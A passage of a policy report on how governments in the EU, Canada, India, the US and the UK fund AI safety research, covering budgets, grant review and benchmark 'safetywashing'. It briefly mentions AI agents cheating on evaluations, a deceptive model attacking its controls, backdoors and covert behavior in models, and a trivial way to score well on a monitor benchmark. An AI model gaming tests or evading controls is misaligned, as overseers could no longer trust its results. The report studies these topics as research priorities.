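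TAILOR and ELSA treated safety as a scientific subject, gave researchers in different countries a shared list of problems, and produced publications and tests that others can use. But a roadmap reduces harm only if somebody pays for the research it recommends. Their work was also mostly about robustness, privacy and human oversight rather than hidden goals in AI systems. The €17 million network of institutes builds on this series, so the EU is, at least in this case, keeping the form of the earlier networks without requiring the same concern with safety.

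### The AI Office buys its own research

The European AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six contracts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
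- harmful manipulation
- wider harms to society

The sixth is for tools to test AI agents. All of this is safety research in the narrow sense, and most of it concerns dangers missing from the 2026 Horizon topics. The AI Office's €9 million therefore pays for more research on loss of control than the €307.3 million was meant to fund.

Much of the difference comes from what the research is for. The AI Office has to judge whether companies have dealt with serious risks, so it needs to know how to measure those risks. A finding that a model is dangerous is useful to the office, which can demand information from the developer and impose fines. American nuclear regulation worked similarly after 1974, when the regulator could order the research it needed. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes AI, so it isn't fully independent.

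Contracts also have drawbacks, because the AI Office decides the questions in advance and the winners deliver a service. A Horizon grant gives scientists more freedom to follow a surprising result, and its €3–5 million can pay to train several doctoral students. The AI Office needs tests it can use soon, which leaves little room for research into why models develop unwanted goals. Europe would need grants for this research even if the AI Office had far more money.

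### Trust as a competitive advantage

The Commission justifies bundling by arguing that Europe can compete by making AI that people trust. In the 2024 call, it argued that more trust would lead to better adoption of new products. The AI Act strengthens this argument because companies that sell high-risk systems will have to show that they are accurate, robust and under human oversight. A research team that finds an inexpensive way to prove robustness helps a company sell its product and protects the people who use it. In the multitask model, this means that the law makes safety work improve the measure that promoters already care about.

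That incentive has weakened. Warso and Keseru report that in 2025, before the AI Act had fully taken effect, the Commission proposed narrowing some of the Act's high-risk categories and postponing deadlines. They see this as part of a wider shift from regulating AI to building it. If companies can wait longer to prove robustness, they have less reason to join projects that study it. The law also gives companies the most reason to work on safety problems that customers or inspectors can see.

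The word "trustworthy" is also too broad to commit anyone to anything specific. In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for giant computing centers, with a focus on industrial uses. She called it the "largest public-private partnership in the world for the development of trustworthy AI". If the word covers a data center and a turbulence model as well as a defense against attacks, officials can praise trustworthy AI every year without spending more on safety.

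The broad category covers privacy and discrimination, and it lets researchers in medicine or transport take up safety questions without joining a new field. But these advantages depend on topics that name a harm and on reviewers who score how well a project reduces it. The 2024 topic came fairly close to meeting these conditions.

In November 2026 the Commission began accepting proposals for a single €44 million project to develop frontier AI that is "safe and computationally efficient". If the winning team spent a quarter of the money on safety, that would be €11 million, more than all six of the AI Office's contracts combined. The team could also spend nearly everything on building the model and add only a chapter on safety. Safety has no score of its own, so much will depend on how reviewers interpret "safe" when they score proposals for excellence and impact.

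## How much safety research do national AI plans buy?

The Commission asked for safe AI in its €44 million call but reserved no money for safety. Some national governments have reserved a specific amount for safety, equal to about 2% of the whole AI plan in Canada and 0.2% in India.

The United States has no single AI plan with a budget. The nearest equivalent is the funding for CAISI, the government's AI testing center. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department.

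| Plan or budget | Money for safety | Whole | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 package | C$50 million | C$2,400 million | 50 ÷ 2,400 = 2.1% |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | ₹20.46 crore | ₹10,371.92 crore | 20.46 ÷ 10,371.92 = 0.20% |
| US, NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | up to $10 million | at least $55 million | 10 ÷ 55 = 18% |
| US, all federal AI research | up to $10 million | $3–4 billion a year (2024) | about 0.3% |

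The Canadian figures come from Goodmans' *Canada Looking to Maintain “Competitive Edge” in AI with $2.4 Billion Commitment*, a law firm's summary, and the Indian figures from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written answer to parliament. A crore is ten million rupees, so India's safety funding was worth about $2.4 million in early 2025. For NIST, Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording Congress agreed on.

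The last row understates safety's share of American spending because the NSF and DARPA also fund safety research. But the 18% makes that share look too high, since NIST's AI work is only a small part of what the government spends on AI.

Safety's share of Canada's and India's plans also depends on how much each plan spends on computing. Canada put C$2 billion of its package into computing. Without that money, safety's share rises from 2.1% to 12.5% (50 ÷ 400). Taking computing out of India's plan raises the share only to 0.35% (20.46 ÷ 5,808.56), so computing costs don't explain why India's figure is so low. Computing money can also support safety research, since researchers who study how models fail need computers too.

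### Canada's safety institute

Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced a package of AI funding in April 2024 to protect the country's "competitive edge" in AI and create well-paid jobs. *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) lists C$350 million for AI adoption, seven times the amount for safety. Rutka wrote it for CIFAR, the research organization that coordinates Canada's AI strategy.

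The C$50 million pays for the Canadian AI Safety Institute over five years, or C$10 million a year. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, describes the institute's two kinds of research. CIFAR manages projects proposed by researchers, and the National Research Council carries out projects chosen by the government. The institute also has an office for policy and international work, so research presumably gets somewhat less than C$10 million a year.

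This is a separate safety budget inside a promotion package. Researchers can choose their own questions at CIFAR, while in the government's stream officials decide what they need to know. A team like proposal D's would therefore have a better chance at CIFAR. But the institute belongs to the department responsible for industry, and the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presents it as a way to lead in both safe development and adoption.

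The ministerial briefing lists the institute's main subjects as assessing the risks of AI models, designing evaluations, and dealing with synthetic content such as fake images. Early on, the institute helped lead work on synthetic content at the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. That work was coordination between governments, so it gives little indication of how much new research the C$50 million will buy.

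Even so, 2% of this package may well be more than Canada had ever spent on AI safety. The government had invested over C$2 billion in AI and digital research since 2017. If safety had received 2% of that, roughly its share of the world's AI articles for 2018–2023, it would have had C$40 million over seven years, or less than C$6 million a year, compared with C$10 million a year for the institute. The real figure was probably lower, because the C$2 billion also covered digital research outside AI. Safety would have needed more than 2.5% of the C$2 billion to exceed the new C$50 million.

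The same thing can happen wherever a government starts a large AI plan after spending little on safety. A 2% share shows that safety ranks low among the government's aims. But a researcher looking for a grant cares more about the amount, which may have nearly doubled or risen from zero.

### India's eight projects

According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, the IndiaAI Mission will similarly provide computing power, Indian-built models and money for startups, along with tools for safe and ethical AI. Its safety part, Safe and Trusted AI, is the smallest of seven. The ministry set aside ₹102.69 crore for overheads and contingencies, five times as much as for safety.

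By February 2025 officials had chosen eight projects under this heading. The last column below shows whether each one counts as safety research under the narrow definition, judging by its title and themes.

| Subject of the project | Lead institutions | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Making generative models forget part of what they learned | IIT Jodhpur | Possibly |
| Artificial data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee | No, fairness |
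| Reducing bias in health care systems | NIT Raipur | No, fairness |
| Explainable AI that protects privacy, for security uses | DIAT Pune; Mindgraph Technology | Mostly not |
| Machine learning that protects privacy | IIT Delhi; IIIT Delhi; IIT Dharwad | No, privacy |
| Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi | No, fairness |
| An open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation | Civic Data Labs | Possibly |
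| Transparency and risk assessment for large language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham | Yes |

At most three of the eight projects count as safety research in the narrow sense. If all eight cost the same, those three get about 0.07% of the mission's budget. None of the eight titles mentions deception, loss of control or help with weapons. But Indian officials may reasonably consider biased medical systems more urgent than models with hidden goals.

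If the eight projects split the whole ₹20.46 crore equally, each would get about ₹2.6 crore, or $300,000. That is less than a third of a typical NSF safety grant, but each dollar pays for more research in India, where salaries are much lower. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes technical standards, is a partner in three of the projects, including the one on language models. This gives their tools a possible route into official use that a university team working alone might not have.

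The larger risk is that the money arrives late or not at all. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* reports that the government first budgeted ₹552 crore for the mission in 2024–25, then cut this to ₹173 crore. If Safe and Trusted AI received only its planned share of the reduced budget, it got about $40,000 that year. Officials may have protected its funding from the cut, and the mission's allocation for the next year was far larger, at ₹2,000 crore.

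Meanwhile, the mission has far exceeded its initial target of 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI. It had 38,000 by December 2025, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. The multitask model would predict that politicians take more interest in a GPU count like this than in the benefits of a fairness tool.

### Institutes without a clear budget in Asia

Safety's share is harder to calculate for Japan and Singapore. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the funding of Japan's institute as unclear. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received $37 million when it was set up in 2022, but the government only later made it the country's safety institute. Some of that money was for work the centre was going to do anyway, so counting all of it as safety funding would be wrong.

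Japan AISI has at least published a practical framework for responding to AI incidents, based on the premise that some are inevitable. Ordinary plans for computer incidents work poorly when nobody can see why a system acts as it does, or nobody can control it. If operators can't tell how far a problem has spread, they may have to shut down everything. The framework therefore covers whether people can observe what the AI is doing and contain it. Adopters of AI would also want this safety work, since containing one faulty part lets the rest keep running.

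Many countries seem to find it easier to set up an institution than to do the technical work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The assessment will miss secret testing, but it is still a good reason not to measure safety research by counting safety institutes.

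### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute opened with a clear safety mission. Araujo and colleagues reported that by October 2024 it had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Like the British and Japanese institutes, it tested advanced models and had no power to regulate them. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered research on evaluating and reducing safety risks. In NIST's announcement, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, defended this work partly as a way to promote technology, calling safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation".

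The Trump administration then changed the institute's vocabulary, its mission or both in several steps:

| When | Change of words | Change of work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | New terms for partner scientists no longer mention "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" | Less interest in tools that trace or label AI-made content; a new priority on "ideological bias" |
| June 2025 | The institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | New duties on foreign competition, foreign regulation and standards |
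| 2026 | NIST's AI consortium drops "safety" from its name | A group on chemical and biological security restarts |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Almost none |

The source for the early 2025 change is a Wired story, which EMEA Tribune reposted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. The terms described the skills NIST expected of outside scientists who worked with the institute. Removing "AI safety" from such a list doesn't stop anyone from testing a model for dangerous abilities, but removing the development of tools that show where an image came from takes away a task. An applicant would also notice both changes before deciding what to offer.

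The institute could have been renamed without being given a new mission. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in late May that an early draft of the press release gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before. Days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) left "safety" out of the name and listed six tasks for the center. Some continue the institute's earlier work, such as testing models and making voluntary agreements with AI companies. Others are plainly about competition, including comparing American AI with that of rivals and representing the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

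According to the list, the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, which favors dangers that testers can already produce on demand over those that might stay hidden in tests. The center also has to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Methods for finding hidden behavior in a Chinese model should work on an American one too, so this work could fund research close to proposal C in the earlier example. Whether anyone uses the methods on American models depends on the companies' agreements with the center.

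According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing before and after a model's release. The center therefore seems to have gained access to more companies under its promotional mission.

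The 2026 renaming changed only the wording. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks from June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### A larger budget for a different reason

Congress said that "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money in fiscal 2026 should go to CAISI. This set a maximum, whereas the genome project's set-aside guaranteed a minimum. Money that Congress provides can also go unspent for a time. In fiscal 2025, when CAISI was changing its mission, NIST committed only $38 million of its $51 million in total AI funding.

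The administration now wants to increase CAISI's budget from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. That would be 37% of NIST's AI budget (27 ÷ 73). In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) give the total as $28 million, apparently because they include an adjustment for inflation. Congress was still working on the request when they presented the update in June.

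CAISI's proposed increase is among the best evidence that promotion can bring money to safety testing. The request would cut NIST's budget by 28%, even without counting projects that individual members of Congress had added. It reduces spending on quantum technology, biotechnology, cybersecurity and basic measurement, and CAISI is the only program on NIST's list that gets an increase. The stated reason for the increase is to "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and the country's dominance over foreign competitors. This administration would probably not have requested such an increase for a center that still presented itself mainly as a safety institute.

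NIST allots $11 million of the extra money to rapid tests of models' abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The other $5 million would go to research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". Testing whether a model gives politically slanted answers could be worthwhile, but it isn't safety research in the narrow sense.

NIST would judge the funding increase by how many reports it publishes on tests of frontier models. It expects 8 in 2027 with the extra money and 4 without, rising to 12 and 5 by 2029. Counting reports is better than counting how many offices adopt AI, because it measures what the center does. But a quick test counts as much as a year-long one, and a warning that stops a dangerous release may never be published.

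### What the center has published

CAISI does most of its own testing and writing, so its output is mainly evaluations and guidance. A list of news items from NIST allows a rough comparison of the periods before and after June 2025:

| Type of work | As the AI Safety Institute | As CAISI and CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | A joint test with the UK institute before a model's release | Several DeepSeek models; DeepSeek V4 Pro; Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3; more joint work with the UK institute |
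| Guidance | Draft guidelines on preventing misuse | Reports on statistics and on monitoring after release; practices for handling incidents; a draft on measuring uplift |
| Partners | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenMined and the government's purchasing agency |

The clearest change is the attention to Chinese companies. Every model named in the center's published assessments since mid-2025 comes from DeepSeek or Z.ai. Testing them serves safety, since both companies release models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. It also serves promotion, because an unfavorable report helps American companies sell their models. The center may be testing American models just as often and keeping the results private, which is common when a company shares an unreleased model. If so, outsiders learn much more about the dangers of foreign AI than about those of American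 AI.

The guidance has changed less. In November 2026 the center published a draft on uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something such as carry out a cyberattack. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027. The draft continues the old institute's interest in misuse. The center's research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a subject close to safety researchers' concern about systems that don't do what people intend.

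In other cases, familiar research is given a new justification. For a report on monitoring AI after its release, the center held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature to learn what people already do and where they get stuck. NIST (2026) says the results can guide research and support "confident AI adoption". The gaps listed in the report, such as the need for better guidance on tracking incidents, would be just as useful to someone who wanted to slow adoption.

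The consortium of outside organizations is a weaker case. It began in 2024 with about 200 members, grew to about 280 and dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, but FedScoop reports that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing in between. The name change makes little difference because the consortium wasn't visibly producing anything. Its revival might make a difference, because NIST is restarting the group on chemical and biological security so that members can share methods for testing those risks.

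The center's agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, could matter more than any single report. The center will help evaluate AI systems when the government is buying them, so a bad result could keep a system out of government offices. But the buyers have orders to get AI into those offices quickly, so the first real test of the agreement will come when a popular American model does badly.

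## How do reviewers, benchmarks and employers reward safety work?

National plans set the budget for safety research, but a researcher deals with calls for proposals, reviewers, benchmarks and eventually an employer. A program's aim of promoting AI could influence any of these, though the evidence that it does is much stronger for some than for others.

### What the call asks for

In 2023 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development gave public housing officials money for crime prevention, including security cameras. Some officials used the cameras to watch tenants, sometimes with facial recognition. When members of Congress demanded action, the department replied that the officials had broken no rules because the grant didn't ban such uses of AI.

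In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) found that US government funding notices rarely include review criteria or conditions specifically for AI. They collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), the government's term for solicitations, that agencies outside defense and intelligence published from 2009 to 2024. They searched these for terms such as "machine learning" and read the 633 matches. Of these, 407 paid for AI work or encouraged grantees to use AI, but only nine of the 407 (about 2%) included such criteria or conditions.

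Most of the nine notices required applicants to disclose how they would use AI or restricted its use. For example, an Environmental Protection Agency notice on water pollution excluded "black box concepts" such as machine learning. A 2018 Justice Department notice came closer to safety research by asking for AI prototypes that outsiders could audit.

The 2% is the share of programs with rules for grantees who use AI, not the share that support safety work. Some agencies paid for safety studies without having any such rule. In 2024, for instance, the State Department offered a grant for reducing the risks of AI-designed chemicals. The data also leave out the NSF and DARPA, where an American safety researcher would probably apply first.

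Bateyko and Levy also found that agencies state the aim of promoting AI mostly in the program description, and that in 109 notices agencies suggested AI as a tool for work on something else. Reviewers often give points for meeting the program's goals, so the description can work as a criterion even when it isn't listed as one. A safety researcher who reads only the listed criteria could misjudge what the reviewers want.

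### Can reviewers recognize good safety research?

Even with ideal criteria, reviewers have to decide which safety proposals are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well people agree on this. An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to questions drawn from real research projects. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

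Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. The final test has 92 pairs, all based on such judgments and with scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases, and proposals near a funding cut-off are usually harder to separate. Replacing the reviewers with AI wouldn't help yet, since the best model in the study scored 60%.

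Real reviewers may agree more often than this. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been unusually alike, and some of the researchers had only six months' experience. Nobody carried out the projects, so the study can't show whether the preferred ones would have reduced more risk.

If reviewers can't judge risk reduction well, a program's other aims will have more influence on the ranking. Suppose reviewers give all five proposals in the earlier example the same score for risk reduction because they can't tell them apart. Mission benefit then decides the ranking, and the promotion program funds B and E for a total of 5 points of risk reduction, as it did when E's proposal oversold its reliability. A separate safety budget would in effect be awarded at random. Two randomly chosen proposals would provide an average total of 10.8 points, compared with 17 for C and D.

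Proposals that combine fields may have an extra disadvantage. A study of whether people can supervise an AI agent, for example, might need psychologists as well as computer scientists. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analyzed all 18,476 proposals to an Australian research program from 2010 to 2014. They gave each a score d, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very different fields, and fitted this curve:

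chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

The chance is 20.5% at d = 0 and 14.7% at d = 1. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and differences between universities did not explain it.

The cause is less clear, because interdisciplinary proposals could also be weaker on average. Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed grant panels and found that reviewers tended to assess only part of such a proposal, from the viewpoint of their own field. But Information Matters (2022) describes no penalty at COST, a European funder that matches reviewers to each proposal's subjects instead of using panels. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021) found that, over a career, interdisciplinary researchers won more and larger grants than similar specialists.

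The penalty seems to depend on how a funder organizes its reviews. It could arise just as easily under a separate safety budget with narrow review panels as in a program that promotes AI. Much technical safety research also stays within computer science and so would not face it.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A team that wins a grant needs results to show, and in AI these are often scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability.

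The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced each model's results to a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

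Here is the same calculation for five invented models and two invented safety tests. Rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The measure of agreement, Spearman's correlation, is

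ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For truthfulness, the squared gaps add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. For jailbreaks they add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180 ÷ 120 = −0.5. A developer could raise the truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but would probably make the jailbreak score worse.

Real benchmarks vary just as widely:

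| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions about long texts | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| It recognizes what people consider ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| It gives answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| It doesn't discriminate in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
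| It resists computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −0.28 |
| It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks are at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability test is. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem.

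A small change in how calibration is scored can change how closely the score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure that captures only calibration error correlated with accuracy at just 0.20 on the same questions.

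A funder that pays for higher scores can therefore fund capability by mistake. Suppose a program promises more money to any team that raises a model's TruthfulQA score from 60 to 70. One team invents a training method that makes the model less misleading and reaches 65. Another does no safety research but switches to a larger model and reaches 72. The second team gets the money, although its larger model probably also contains more information about biological weapons. Officials who want more capable AI have little reason to object, but a separate safety budget that paid by score would also fund the second team.

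One remedy is to compare methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because later users of a popular benchmark tend to drop such precautions. They prefer tests designed to remove the effect of capability, such as calibration error. Funders can also exclude work whose safety gains come mainly from capability, as the NSF did in its 2023 safety program.

Truthfulness still matters when the correlation is high, but Ren and colleagues argue that developers will probably improve it anyway as their models get better, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that remain or get worse. This is a reasonable way to spend scarce public money, but it assumes that the correlation will hold. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

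### What later tests found

Some newer benchmarks separate safety from capability better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more factually accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability.

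Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such correlations can be unreliable when few models are tested. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures, which looked like a trade-off, but with eighteen models it was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven, the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their strongest results probably hold, but small differences between their benchmarks may mean little.

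Wang and colleagues also found a simple way to cheat. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an AI agent's behavior are safe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This beats five of the 21 real models, all of which can at least partly tell safe from unsafe. A team paid according to this score could do well with an unusable monitor. Scoring only how often a model correctly clears safe records would reward a program that always answers "safe", so a funder needs to check both how often a monitor misses unsafe records and how often it flags safe ones.

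### New words for the same research

Researchers can also please a funder by relabeling their work. Ren and colleagues suggest that some present capability research as safety research to win grants, although they have no data on how often this happens. In a program that promotes AI, the more likely temptation is to present safety research as a way to speed up adoption. This may do no harm if the research stays the same.

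Scientists in other fields talk openly about reframing proposals to suit funders. A University of Illinois researcher told Government Executive (2026) that proposals that plainly study climate change "get through with no problem" if they never use the phrase "climate change". When UKRI (2026), Britain's main research funder, surveyed 650 applicants to a pilot program, 41% said that without the program they would have repurposed their proposal for another of UKRI's open calls. Another 20% would have tried one of its strategic programs, and 23% a different funder. Repurposing can involve real changes to the research, so these answers don't show how much of the original plan would have survived.

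In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required many researchers to remove language about diversity from the descriptions of projects it was already funding. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed 37,790 grants that kept their funding. Software uses the descriptions to assign grants to categories, including minority health. Of the projects in that category, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group.

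Reviewers checked a random 50 of the projects that had dropped out of the category and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before. But in 49 of the 70 cases where they compared old and new summaries, the stated aims had changed as well as the wording. Xie and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the research itself stayed the same. *Science under Threat?* (2026) suggests that some research changes under this kind of pressure. American economists responded to politically sensitive words in the full text of their papers too, although most of those estimates are imprecise.

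The Federation of American Scientists counted the NSF's safety grants using their abstracts. Such a count could now fall either because researchers avoid the word "trustworthy" or because they have stopped studying the subject, and it would be impossible to tell which from the abstracts alone.

### Do researchers follow the money?

Publications are better evidence than proposals of what researchers study. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, compared 10,475 British scientists, some with grants on themes chosen by the funder and others with grants for their own ideas. Those with themed grants changed their subjects more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the money ran out. According to an LSE blog post (2019) about targeted NIH grants, winners' papers moved toward the funder's aims, but the effect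 faded after four to five years.

Other studies disagree about how much researchers change topics for a grant. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers shifted toward the grant's topic. The shift was largest at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's counterpart to DARPA, and smaller under general NSF calls. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found no clear evidence in Norway and Switzerland that targeted grants changed researchers' topics more than open grants did. Papers that credited a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' other work changed less. This is consistent with scientists giving the funder what it asked for and otherwise keeping their own agenda.

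A funding call can also influence applicants who don't win. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) found that applicants to a Swedish foundation moved toward a call's topic at about the same rate whether or not they got the money. Writing the proposal may have changed their plans, or they may have applied because they were already moving that way.

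None of these studies is about AI, but together they suggest that a single grant from a promotion program is unlikely to permanently change what a safety researcher works on, and that a one-year project is unlikely to turn a robotics group into a safety group. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) found signs in biomedicine that teams working outside their specialty produce less influential papers, which supports funding people who already work on safety.

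### What companies select

Many safety researchers work for AI companies or hope to, so those companies' preferences matter even to people with public grants. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
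| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 4% |
| Honesty | 4% |
| Systems that are safe by design | 3% |
| Making models unlearn dangerous skills | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1% |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0% |
| Control of untrustworthy AI | 0% |

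Delaney and colleagues consider three reasons for a company to fund safety research: its reputation, regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Usefulness is a good reason to fund work on human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful. Benchmarks for this kind of research are also hard to separate from capability, as the results for MT-Bench and QuALITY suggest. Regulation may be a bigger reason to fund interpretability, since many governments have considered requiring companies to explain decisions made by AI.

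They expected three subjects to progress slowly without outside money: deliberately misaligned models, safety among several AI systems, and safety by design. A promotion program could fill some of these gaps. For example, the armed forces need groups of agents that work together safely, which is one of AI Forge's subjects.

These figures are more than two years old and cover only published papers, and companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private. The count included no papers on control. But one of the questions behind the proposals in the Baig and colleagues study concerns a deceptive model attacking the controls on it, and most of the questions came from projects in Anthropic's own fellowship program. So companies' priorities can change quickly, and some companies now support research with no obvious use in a product.

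Nobody seems to have tracked which safety subjects lead to university jobs. Benchmark results presumably help there too, because a hiring committee can understand them without knowing the field. But they are becoming cheap to produce. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that search the literature, propose a fix for one failure in a model, train the model for about half an hour and repeat the process to improve its safety scores. Anthropic chose this work for automation partly because a benchmark can measure whether a fix succeeds, so no fallible person has to judge it. A funder that pays people for similar gains may soon be overpaying. Research with no agreed test still needs human judges, who often disagree.

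## Does safety research do better with its own budget?

A separate budget at least lets judges concentrate on safety when no benchmark can settle which proposal is best. Two British public bodies fund safety research from separate budgets. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and gives grants to outside researchers. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for ambitious projects that may well fail. The institute's largest safety program is worth £27 million, including money from companies and charities, and ARIA's is worth £59 million.

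### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by the first awards in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, several philanthropic funders, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

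Applicants could work toward either of two goals in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and the other is to design systems that don't attempt such actions. Both concern what a system is trying to do, which most bundled programs have left out.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone can act on the results, and whether the team is likely to deliver. None of them mentions growth or competitiveness. The fourth comes closest, because applicants should consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. Policy recommendations also count as useful results, so a finding that a system should stay out of service might qualify. But the Institute wants "mitigations" for the risks of misaligned AI, and proposal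 D in the earlier example would not produce one.

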